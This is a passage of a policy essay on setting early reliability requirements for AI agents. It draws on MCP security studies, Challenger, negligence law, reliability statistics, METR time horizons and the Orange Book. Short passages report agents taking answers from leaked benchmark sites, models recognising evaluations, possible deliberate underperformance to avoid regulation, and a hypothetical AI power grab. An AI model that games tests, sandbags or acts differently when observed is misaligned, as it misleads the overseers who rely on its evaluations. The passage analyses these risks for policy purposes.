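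Model Context Protocol (2024), the launch specification, did not yet include authentication (checking who is calling) or authorization (deciding what the caller may do) in the protocol's core. In March 2025 the developers added an authorization framework (Model Context Protocol 2025, change log) based on OAuth, a common standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account. Authorization was still "OPTIONAL" in the protocol's text. In June 2025 the developers required checks that an access token was meant for the server receiving it. In November they changed the preferred way for programs to register with a server, and in July 2026 they announced further "authorization hardening" on the Model Context Protocol blog.

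In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% offered their tools with no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed keys or tokens. The researchers could fully test 119 of the OAuth servers, and every one had at least one flaw. They also found a company server, intended for internal use, that let anyone look up more than 5,000 customer records, including names and home addresses.

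For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 41%, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Padilla also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including ways to reach databases and internal cloud systems.

These percentages probably overstate the harm. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classed more than half of 8,401 projects as abandoned or of little value. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the median server in the official registry had a single "star", the mark users give to code they like.

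It is also unclear whether a security requirement in 2024 would have helped. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, MCP's designers had in mind one application talking to a program on the same computer, where there is no remote caller to identify. A requirement for that setting could easily have missed the problems of remote servers. In March 2025 the specification recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with a server automatically. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that supported this feature and found flaws in how 96.6% of them handled it. By November the developers had demoted it to a fallback. Making it compulsory at the start would have spread the flawed practice further.

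A narrower rule would have avoided much of this difficulty. It could have required anyone who connects private data to an MCP server on the internet to check who is calling, by any method they like. Web developers had known for decades why that check matters, so writing the rule required no experience with agents. It would have covered the customer-records server and exempted the demonstrations. It would have had to bind the people who run servers, though, because a specification can't force anyone to follow it. A requirement is most likely to improve a default when the people writing it already understand the hazard from somewhere else.

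The protocol also offers some evidence on how hard it is to change a default. In March 2025 its developers replaced the original method of sending messages to remote servers. Six months later, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that only 27.9% of client programs had adopted the replacement. The developers can still make deep changes to the specification, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log for July lists the removal of both sessions and the opening handshake. But getting thousands of separate operators to follow a new specification is harder and slower than writing it.

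The closest proposal for reliability itself is in Princeton CITP's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues advise organisations to set thresholds for consistency, robustness, predictability and severity before an agent moves from a test environment into real work. The thresholds would depend on the use, so a chatbot that handles payments would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Organisations would also repeat the tests at intervals, because an update can make an agent less reliable. But the researchers also tell the US standards institute that the field has not agreed on how to measure agent reliability. Until it does, two companies could report the same score for quite different performance, much as European laboratories disagreed about nanomaterials.

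### How a failure rate becomes normal

The argument from habits starts from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something their own standards once ruled out.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not expect gas to damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. Their tests indicated that a ring would still seal with nearly twice that damage, and they judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence, accepted the risk and launched. Each acceptance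 then became the baseline for judging the next case.

By 1985 gas was getting past the first ring on some flights. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, which the manager of the booster project then waived for every flight that followed. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the rings had flown. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The shuttle broke apart the next day, and all seven people on board died. In Vaughan's account, managers had mostly followed procedure and had come to see the damage as normal, and they hadn't knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

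The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew were weak evidence about rare disasters, even if a sceptic could defend relying on them as learning from experience. A shuttle that failed on one flight in 25 would still have had about a 38% chance of such a run. People also missed a link in the record between cold and ring damage. The presidential commission on the accident found damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. On the eve of the launch, the engineers and managers had not compared the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

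A harder objection is that NASA did have an early requirement. Its engineers had decided before the first flight that gas should not damage the rings, yet NASA gradually came to accept such damage. The requirement did make each exception visible, because somebody had to sign for it. Without it, the damage would have seemed normal. But the person who could waive the launch constraint was also responsible for keeping the boosters flying. *Challenger* therefore supports having somebody outside the project enforce the requirement, but it is poor evidence that setting one early is enough.

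### How work hardens around the rate

Once people accept a failure rate, they plan around it. Suppose a clinic's agent handles 100,000 refills a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to fix each error, the clinic will staff for 500 hours of work a year, or about a quarter of a full-time job. If a regulator later requires a pharmacist to check every refill, at three minutes each, the clinic will need 5,000 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. That is ten times what it staffed for, and some of the people who used to do this work will have left or lost practice.

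Promotions can reinforce this. A manager who brought in the agent and cut waiting times will probably be promoted, and will later be the person who hears complaints about it. An employee who keeps asking for more checks makes the department look slow. Such an employee can cite a published company policy, although the company can rewrite it.

Organisations sometimes tighten their requirements, particularly after an accident. NASA redesigned the shuttle's booster joint after it failed on *Challenger* in 1986. In 2003 it lost *Columbia* because a piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. The board that investigated the accident explicitly compared it with *Challenger*. NASA had fixed the joint but had not changed how it judged recurring damage.

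Several writers have recently applied Vaughan's idea to AI. In "The Normalization of Deviance in AI" (December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as dependable when it isn't, and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. That month the programmer Simon Willison applied the argument to coding agents, which many developers allow to run commands without asking first. In January 2026 he predicted a "Challenger disaster" in coding-agent security and admitted to taking the same risks himself. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a similar comparison with Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, where officials overlooked uncomfortable facts while formally complying with procedure. Kierans and colleagues worry that AI companies could do the same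 when they use their most advanced systems internally, out of regulators' sight.

These are analogies, and none of the writers measured whether people's tolerance for AI errors had risen. Lighter checking doesn't prove that it has, because the reduction may have been planned. Utah's physicians review fewer refills as its pilot proceeds, but the state wrote down the steps before the pilot began. Normalization would mean that reviewers started skipping checks because nothing had gone wrong lately, or that officials lowered a pass mark to match what the system was achieving.

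### When custom becomes the legal standard

Common practice in an industry can also affect what the law requires. In a US negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what others in the same trade usually do is evidence of that. If most clinics accept a 2% error rate, a clinic can cite that in its defense when a patient sues. Published standards can also be evidence. Kierans and colleagues argue that even a voluntary framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may carry weight in court. An early standard could therefore give judges a benchmark besides what a company's competitors do.

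Following industry custom is not a complete defence, however. In March 1928 two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the US east coast when each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the storm warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a receiver cost little and could have saved the barges. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

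This weakens the argument from habits, since a court can reject a bad custom without any earlier rule. But it can do so only after someone has suffered a loss and sued. The case is also easier to prove if the better precaution already exists. Radios were on sale in 1928 and some tugs carried them, whereas a patient may struggle to show that a more reliable refill agent was available if nobody has built one. Medicine is a particular problem, because US courts have traditionally let doctors' own customs define proper care. In 1974 Washington's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for omitting a simple glaucoma test that their profession did not routinely give to patients under 40, but few other courts have followed it. Regulators can also entrench old practice, for instance by letting manufacturers get a new medical device cleared by comparing it with an old one.

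### Bad rules persist too

The argument from defaults applies equally to rules. In 2007 the EU adopted INSPIRE, a directive that made member states publish environmental maps and data in common formats. It had successes, and by 2023 people could find more than 95% of the required datasets through one website. But its specifications were designed for data that rarely changes. According to Faveri and colleagues, the Netherlands later had to build costly workarounds for live air-quality readings. Spain spent €48 million converting its property records to the required format, then found that the converted records didn't work well with modern cloud systems. Greece ran separate systems for the EU and for its own use.

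An early reliability rule could have the same effect. Suppose a regulator required refill agents to agree with physicians 99% of the time. Companies would build their logs, tests and compliance teams around agreement. If researchers later showed that agreement misses the most dangerous errors, those companies would have good reason to resist a better measure, and in court they could cite their compliance as evidence of care. Staff could get used to passing the test, as others get used to a failure rate. Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in Japan before Fukushima.

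The usual answer, from Collingridge, is to make rules easy to revise. The nanomaterials project's software could take in new definitions, and its developers adapted it when the Commission revised its definition in 2022. MCP's developers included a formal policy for retiring old features in their plans for the July 2026 version. But a rule that officials can easily amend is also easy to relax or set aside when a deadline approaches, as NASA's launch constraint was.

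## Whether reliability comes with capability, and how long proof takes

If better models were automatically more reliable, the case for early requirements would be weaker, since the failure rates people get used to would fall without any rule. Agents became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, but while some aspects of their reliability also improved, others hardly changed. Even a very reliable agent needs a long record before anyone can show that it is reliable, which limits what a strict requirement can achieve early on.

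### How reliability changed as agents improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability comes with capability in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran agents built on these models through two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks in which an agent must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the other 24.

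Each agent tried every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, so that any remaining variation had other causes. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats. Agents rated their own confidence after each task, and a language model checked the transcripts for broken rules. From all this the researchers computed twelve metrics:

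| Dimension | What the metrics cover | What happened in newer or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost the same | Little improvement; smaller models often did as well or better |
| Robustness (3) | Tool failures, changed formats, reworded instructions | Most models near the maximum on the first two; rewording still caused failures, far more in some models than in others |
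| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score combining the two | The match improved clearly; telling successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Bounded severity (2) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Violations became much rarer; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind |

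The overall reliability score on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but the reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. About four fifths of the gain in reliability between the least and the most accurate agent came from predictability, while consistency barely changed. On Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, one agent solved 34.7% of the tasks and another 71.5%, yet both scored 0.70 for reaching the same outcome on repeated runs. An agent would get that score if one run in five ended differently from the other four on nearly half its tasks, and all five runs ended the same way on the rest.

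The overall gain in reliability looks small partly because of the scale used. The failure rate fell by about three quarters, from 83% for the least accurate agent to 20% for the most accurate, while the shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. The reliability score also had less room to rise, because it counts an agent that fails every time as perfectly consistent. In the engineers' sense of reliability, the drop in failures is a large gain, so capability does help. But an agent that fails on 20% of its tasks would still have to fail 200 times less often to reach three nines (99.9% success).

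The researchers corrected a mistake in their preprint, where the formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task that did not end the same way in all five runs. Four successes out of five now score 0.36. Consistency scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the preprint and from 0.55 to 0.87 after the correction, though the corrected scores also cover newer models. The main finding held up. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Two benchmarks are still a narrow sample, and each agent ran in only one software setup, so another setup might give quite different results.

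*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. It measured how consistent agents' outputs and sequences of actions were on three benchmarks, and found that a minor change to a task could make an agent's whole strategy collapse, even when the agent had the knowledge it needed. The tracker has no results for the strongest current models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. This test measured the quality of the work, so it doesn't show whether consistency has improved since mid-2026.

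A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability would stop being a separate concern at that limit, but current agents are far from it. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, and so on for each further nine. They therefore don't believe their own trend will continue in a straight line, which would reach 100% reliability in three years. They call their findings tentative.

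### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something close to this gap. It times skilled people on software tasks, has a model try each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

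GPT-5, released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR first estimated about 14.5 hours and 1 hour 3 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the ratio between the two horizons seemed to grow from about 5 to about 14. However, the 14.5-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR has since corrected a modelling mistake, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

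Long tasks offer more chances to fail, which explains only part of the gap. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate per minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes rather than 25, so it failed on short tasks more often than a constant rate predicts. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could identify the tasks on which GPT-5 always succeeds could rely on it for those.

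METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow along a similar trend, as the 50% and 80% horizons have. If they all double every four months, the 50% horizon leads the 80% horizon by about ten months and the 99% horizon by a little under three years. This is the best quantitative case that reliability follows capability after a delay.

 

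Those delays are not safe to plan around, however, because the measurements behind them are delicate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length hardly makes a task harder for a model. A small change in ability can therefore move an 80% horizon a long way within that range, which is where GPT-5's lay. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times stayed within 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

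Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models kept improving quickly on some abilities but did worse where success was a matter of judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

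### How small error rates add up

A low failure rate per step can produce a high failure rate for a whole task. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failed step spoils the result, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 70-step task succeeds about 50% of the time if p is 99%, and about 93% of the time if p is 99.9%.

This formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a mistake, but agents often do. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step, so it completes the 70 steps 93% of the time rather than 50%.

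Failures can also cluster. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Across all runs, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole task. But if an early slip makes later ones more likely, for instance because the agent copies a wrong figure into its notes and keeps using it, a tester who measured only first steps would be too optimistic. For these reasons, a requirement should normally apply to the finished task and allow for errors that are fixed before they cause harm, such as a bad line of code that the agent rewrites, but not for those that can't be undone, such as a wrong tablet that a patient has swallowed.

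### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some value, a tester looks for the p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as one in a thousand.

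Here is what that means for a clinic whose agent handles 100,000 refills a year, if a pharmacist takes three minutes to check each one:

| Success rate to show | Trials with no failure | Time needed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 1 day | 15 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 11 days | 150 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 110 days | 1,500 hours |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 3 years | 15,000 hours |

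If one failure occurs, showing 99.9% reliability takes about 4,700 trials rather than 3,000. Even an agent that just meets the requirement, failing on average once in a thousand trials, has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. To pass about three times in four, an agent would have to fail only a tenth as often as the requirement allows.

Existing tests of agents fall well short of these numbers. If physicians had found no errors in the first 250 refills of a Utah pilot, the true error rate could still have been 1.2%. After another 1,000 refills without an error, it could still have been 0.24%. Running GAIA's 165 tasks five times gives 825 trials, so even with a perfect score, the true failure rate could be 0.36%. It could be higher still, because repeating one task five times gives less information than running five different tasks.

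This method is far too slow to verify aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one machine running day and night, or 34 years for ten thousand machines.

### Why engineers do not rely on testing alone

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in "The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software" (1993). They also considered whether having several teams write the same program separately, and taking the majority output, would get around the problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, they should fail together extremely rarely. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli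 concluded that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, they should put the chance of another s hours without one at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only 50%. To be confident about a billion hours, an observer must either have watched for longer than that or have had very good reasons for confidence at the start.

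Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to cars in "Driving to Safety" (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, they would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries and minor crashes are much more common, so evidence about them arrives sooner, but a car that has fewer minor crashes does not necessarily have fewer fatal ones.

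### When a clean record stops applying

All of these calculations assume that future use will resemble the trials. A refill agent with 30,000 clean refills at a city clinic has no track record with a newly approved drug or a pharmacy that formats its records differently. Bloomfield and Rushby see a particular problem with general-purpose models, because developers don't know what systems their models will become part of. Each company that builds a product on the model has to work out the hazards again.

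Updates also interrupt the record. A clinic that handles 100,000 refills a year and receives a new model every two months sees fewer than 17,000 refills per version. Even if none goes wrong, the clinic can't show a success rate above about 99.98% for any version. Twenty clinics that pooled their records could just about show 99.999% before the next update arrived. If a developer argues that an update changed very little, the old record counts only as far as that argument is sound. Delivering an update can also cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers.

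A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. In the GAIA runs, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and Princeton's researchers found many cases where an agent had gone straight to a website that hosted the answers. They closed these leaks for the final version. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This matters only if a model takes more care when it recognises a test. In that case, 300,000 failure-free trials put an upper bound on its failure rate in tests but show little about its failure rate with patients. Running the agent silently on live cases, while a doctor makes the decisions, avoids much of this problem.

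### What slow evidence means for timing

Measurement and logging should start early, because nobody can speed up evidence collection later. If a hospital records every refill, correction and model version from the first day, it may already have 30,000 usable trials when a regulator proposes a 99.99% requirement. Without those records, it would have to start from zero while its patients are exposed to an unknown failure rate.

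The same arithmetic counts against requiring developers to prove very high reliability before any use. Proving 99.999% reliability before an agent's first unsupervised refill would take 300,000 checked refills with no error, all on one version. Few developers could do that, however good their agents were. Such a rule would in practice be a ban, unless officials accepted weaker evidence, which would make the number meaningless. A ban may be right for some uses, but a legislature should then debate it as a ban. A 99.9% requirement is more practical, since a busy clinic could check the necessary 3,000 refills in less than two weeks.

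Staged release reduces the need for proof in advance by limiting how many people a hidden fault can reach. Suppose a clinic lets an agent handle 300 refills alone and then doubles the total at each stage, passing 300,000 after ten doublings. If the agent hasn't failed yet, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an observer with no prior opinion an even chance of seeing the first failure during the next doubling. Staging therefore mostly finds failures while they are few rather than preventing them. That may be acceptable when one failure harms one patient and a doctor can treat the harm, but staging is a poor method when the first failure could kill thousands.

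Simulation allows many trials to be run quickly, but only of situations its designers included. If one real patient in a thousand has a combination of conditions that the simulator never produces, simulated refills can't show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, however many are run. A test that marks 1% of answers wrongly also can't confirm a 99.9% success rate, and nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks contained errors.

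Strong prior evidence can greatly shorten testing. If engineers are 90% sure that an agent fails only once in 100,000 refills, and think that it otherwise fails once in 1,000, then 3,000 clean refills should make them about 99.4% sure of the lower rate. The rule of three would require 100 times as many trials. But if the alternative is one failure in 20,000, the same 3,000 refills raise their confidence only from 90% to 91%. Most of their confidence then comes from whatever made them 90% sure before testing, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that experience with similar systems or a good development process could justify much confidence in very low failure rates.

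Engineers of critical systems therefore use test results as only one part of a safety case, which must also cover how the rest of the system contains failures. When little is known about how a component will behave, Bloomfield and Rushby advise adding another to compensate for it, such as a simple "guard" that checks each action as it happens. For example, a refill agent might choose the wrong dose once in a thousand refills, and a short conventional program could block any dose outside the approved range. Engineers can examine such a program line by line, which they can't do with a large model. They would still have to work out which errors it misses, since a guard that checks only the range will let through a normal dose of the wrong drug.

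## The case against setting requirements early

Opponents of early rules also worry about lasting choices, but they mean laws. In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) compare passing a lasting AI statute to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake".

The case combines five claims. Nobody yet knows how AI systems will fail. Companies will game whatever measure a rule uses, or new technology will make it obsolete. The fixed costs of compliance favour large companies. Delaying deployment deprives people of its benefits. And rules are hard to repeal. A reader can accept any of these without the others, and some bear more on how to write an early rule than on whether to have one.

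### Whether anyone can specify the failures yet

Leicht writes in *A Moving Target* that the drafters of the EU's AI Act had to change what it regulated several times. They first regulated finished AI products, then hurriedly added duties for general-purpose models, based partly on how much computing power went into training them. Developers then found they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer while answering, and a threshold based on training does not count that computing. Leicht is unsure whether a law should cover models, products or companies, and concludes that nobody knows enough yet to regulate AI comprehensively.

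Leicht doesn't think governments should simply wait, though. In 2025 he opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, which the US Senate struck from a bill by 99 to 1. He also supports reporting duties, whistleblower protection and outside testing, because they make sense whichever AI technique comes next.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that very advanced AI poses a deeper problem because nobody could write down exactly what it has to do. His former colleagues at an engineering firm, who built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, could do this for a part. They could require it, for example, to report a measurement at fixed intervals with no more than a stated error. But much of the value of an AI that founds and runs companies, he argues, would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in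 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist yet.

Byrnes argues that limiting a specification to what the AI must not do, such as break the law, doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to engineer that reliably either. He also objects to setting targets only for narrow tasks. He accepts that a model might reach 99.99% reliability on a particular task in a particular setting, but compares this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track when it could still fail at high speed in cold rain.

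Byrnes considers rigorous engineering the bare minimum, because a very capable AI might get its first chance to seize power in conditions that no safe test had reproduced, and people might be unable to undo the result. He does not conclude that developers should deploy first and write the specification later. If he is right, the lack of a specification is as much a reason to delay deployment as to delay setting requirements.

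Most of today's high-stakes uses are narrower. Pharmacists can list many of the ways a prescription-refill agent could go wrong before anyone builds it, as the Utah board members did with flecainide. Where nobody can list the failures yet, rule makers can leave that part of the requirements undefined, as some AI companies do for the highest levels in their frontier safety frameworks. But an undefined requirement offers no protection if the system arrives before the requirement is defined.

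### China's deep synthesis rules

China's experience shows how quickly an early AI rule can become outdated. Its regulators signed rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-generated content, on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The text, translated as *Regulations on the Indepth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022), seems to have become public only on 11 December. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT soon made the rules and their terminology obsolete, and that the regulators had to write new ones within a year.

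The wording of the rules suggests that this is only partly true. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on Deep Synthesis in Internet-based Information Services* (2022) define the technology to include any use of deep learning to generate text, and give question-and-answer systems as an example. They therefore covered services like ChatGPT when they took effect in January 2023.

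The regulators had mainly been thinking about deception when they published a draft in January 2022, which DigiChina translated as *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022). The duties that China Justice Observer lists include refuting rumours spread with the technology and assessing the safety of tools that edit faces or voices. Such duties don't help much when a chatbot gives an honest user a wrong answer. New measures on generative AI, in force from August 2023, required providers to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft had required the output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee, but the regulators softened that requirement before the measures took effect.

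The older rules still applied, and China's labelling rules of March 2025, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), explicitly build on them. The broad definition remained usable after ChatGPT's release, and regulators took less than a year to add what they had missed. Countries that would need a new statute for each addition might take much longer.

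### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense tried early requirements on a larger scale. In the 1960s it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but its experts advised that no existing system could keep secret files from uncleared users. In August 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The criteria became a department standard in December 1985, and a centre at the National Security Agency rated commercial products against them.

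The table summarises the classes as the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) describes them. The counts come from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | 1 |
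| C2 | Logins and audit records make each user accountable | 32 |
| B1 | The system labels data and enforces access rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and checks for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
| B3 | A small, tamperproof core controls every access | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 |

This requirement was graded, so a computer that mixed more secret data with less trusted users needed a higher class. Companies were expected to begin at C2, treat B1 as "training wheels" and then build systems for B2 and above. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations reached B2 or higher.

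Evaluations were slow, partly because the people who wrote the criteria disagreed about what they meant, as Schaefer, then the centre's chief scientist, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* The centre settled these disagreements through written interpretations, which took weeks to years and tended to add requirements. Some companies gave up when their hardware became obsolete before the evaluation finished. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF security software as an example of C2, but RACF received only a C1 rating. Insiders give different reasons for this. Lipner recalls that RACF did not stop new files from exposing data left over from deleted ones, while Schaefer recalls that customers could turn off the audit log.

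The classes were written for stand-alone machines. By 1991 many organisations were connecting their computers, but the National Research Council found that no rated computer had been evaluated with its network software, and that adding the software would formally void the rating for some. The standard also emphasised secrecy, while many businesses cared more about keeping their data accurate. Nor did it suit all military work. In a Navy experiment with secure messages, a system that followed the mathematical model behind the higher classes was almost unusable. Schaefer couldn't persuade the centre's director or most of its office chiefs to use any rated product.

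The criteria's authors found some of these flaws early but did not fix them. According to Schaefer, the centre's managers feared that reopening the text after August 1983 would delay agreement among the armed services, so he and his colleagues had to defend criteria they knew were flawed. By 1991 companies had invested so much in rated systems that the National Research Council recommended building on the old criteria rather than discarding them.

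In 1999 governments replaced the Orange Book with an international scheme, the Common Criteria, which lets requirements vary more by product type. At first it kept much of the old paperwork. Outside researchers soon showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the US body that runs the scheme concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of specific features.

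Lipner judges that the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built products, and few customers valued the changes it required. Those problems might have arisen whenever the government acted. The features of class C2 are common today, though Lipner isn't sure the Orange Book is the reason. Schaefer still prefers its short list of classes to the Common Criteria, and believes companies would have resisted building secure systems without a published standard. But he concedes that the Orange Book's authors overestimated how much of its material engineers had already proved in practice.

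The National Research Council proposed that independent reviewers examine a design early, before mistakes became too expensive to fix. They would judge the finished product largely from reports of how it performed in use, so that it could reach customers sooner.

### Measures that companies game or technology outgrows

Orange Book evaluators relied heavily on documents because they could not test security directly. Companies responded by hiring people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the engineers.

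Leicht expects similar trouble with AI rules that take effect when a model reaches a certain test score. A developer could train a model specifically for the test, or make it underperform to stay outside the rule. Leaving the decision to an expert panel would avoid this, but then companies couldn't predict when the rule would apply. Dickinson and Frazier expect thresholds based on computing power to catch more and more ordinary models over time, while Leicht's account of the AI Act suggests that they could also miss powerful ones.

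A common reply is to regulate outcomes instead of designs. A design rule might require a refill agent's developer to use a particular kind of model or consult two databases. An outcome rule would limit how often a wrong dose reaches a patient and let the developer decide how, so it would still make sense if the technology changed.

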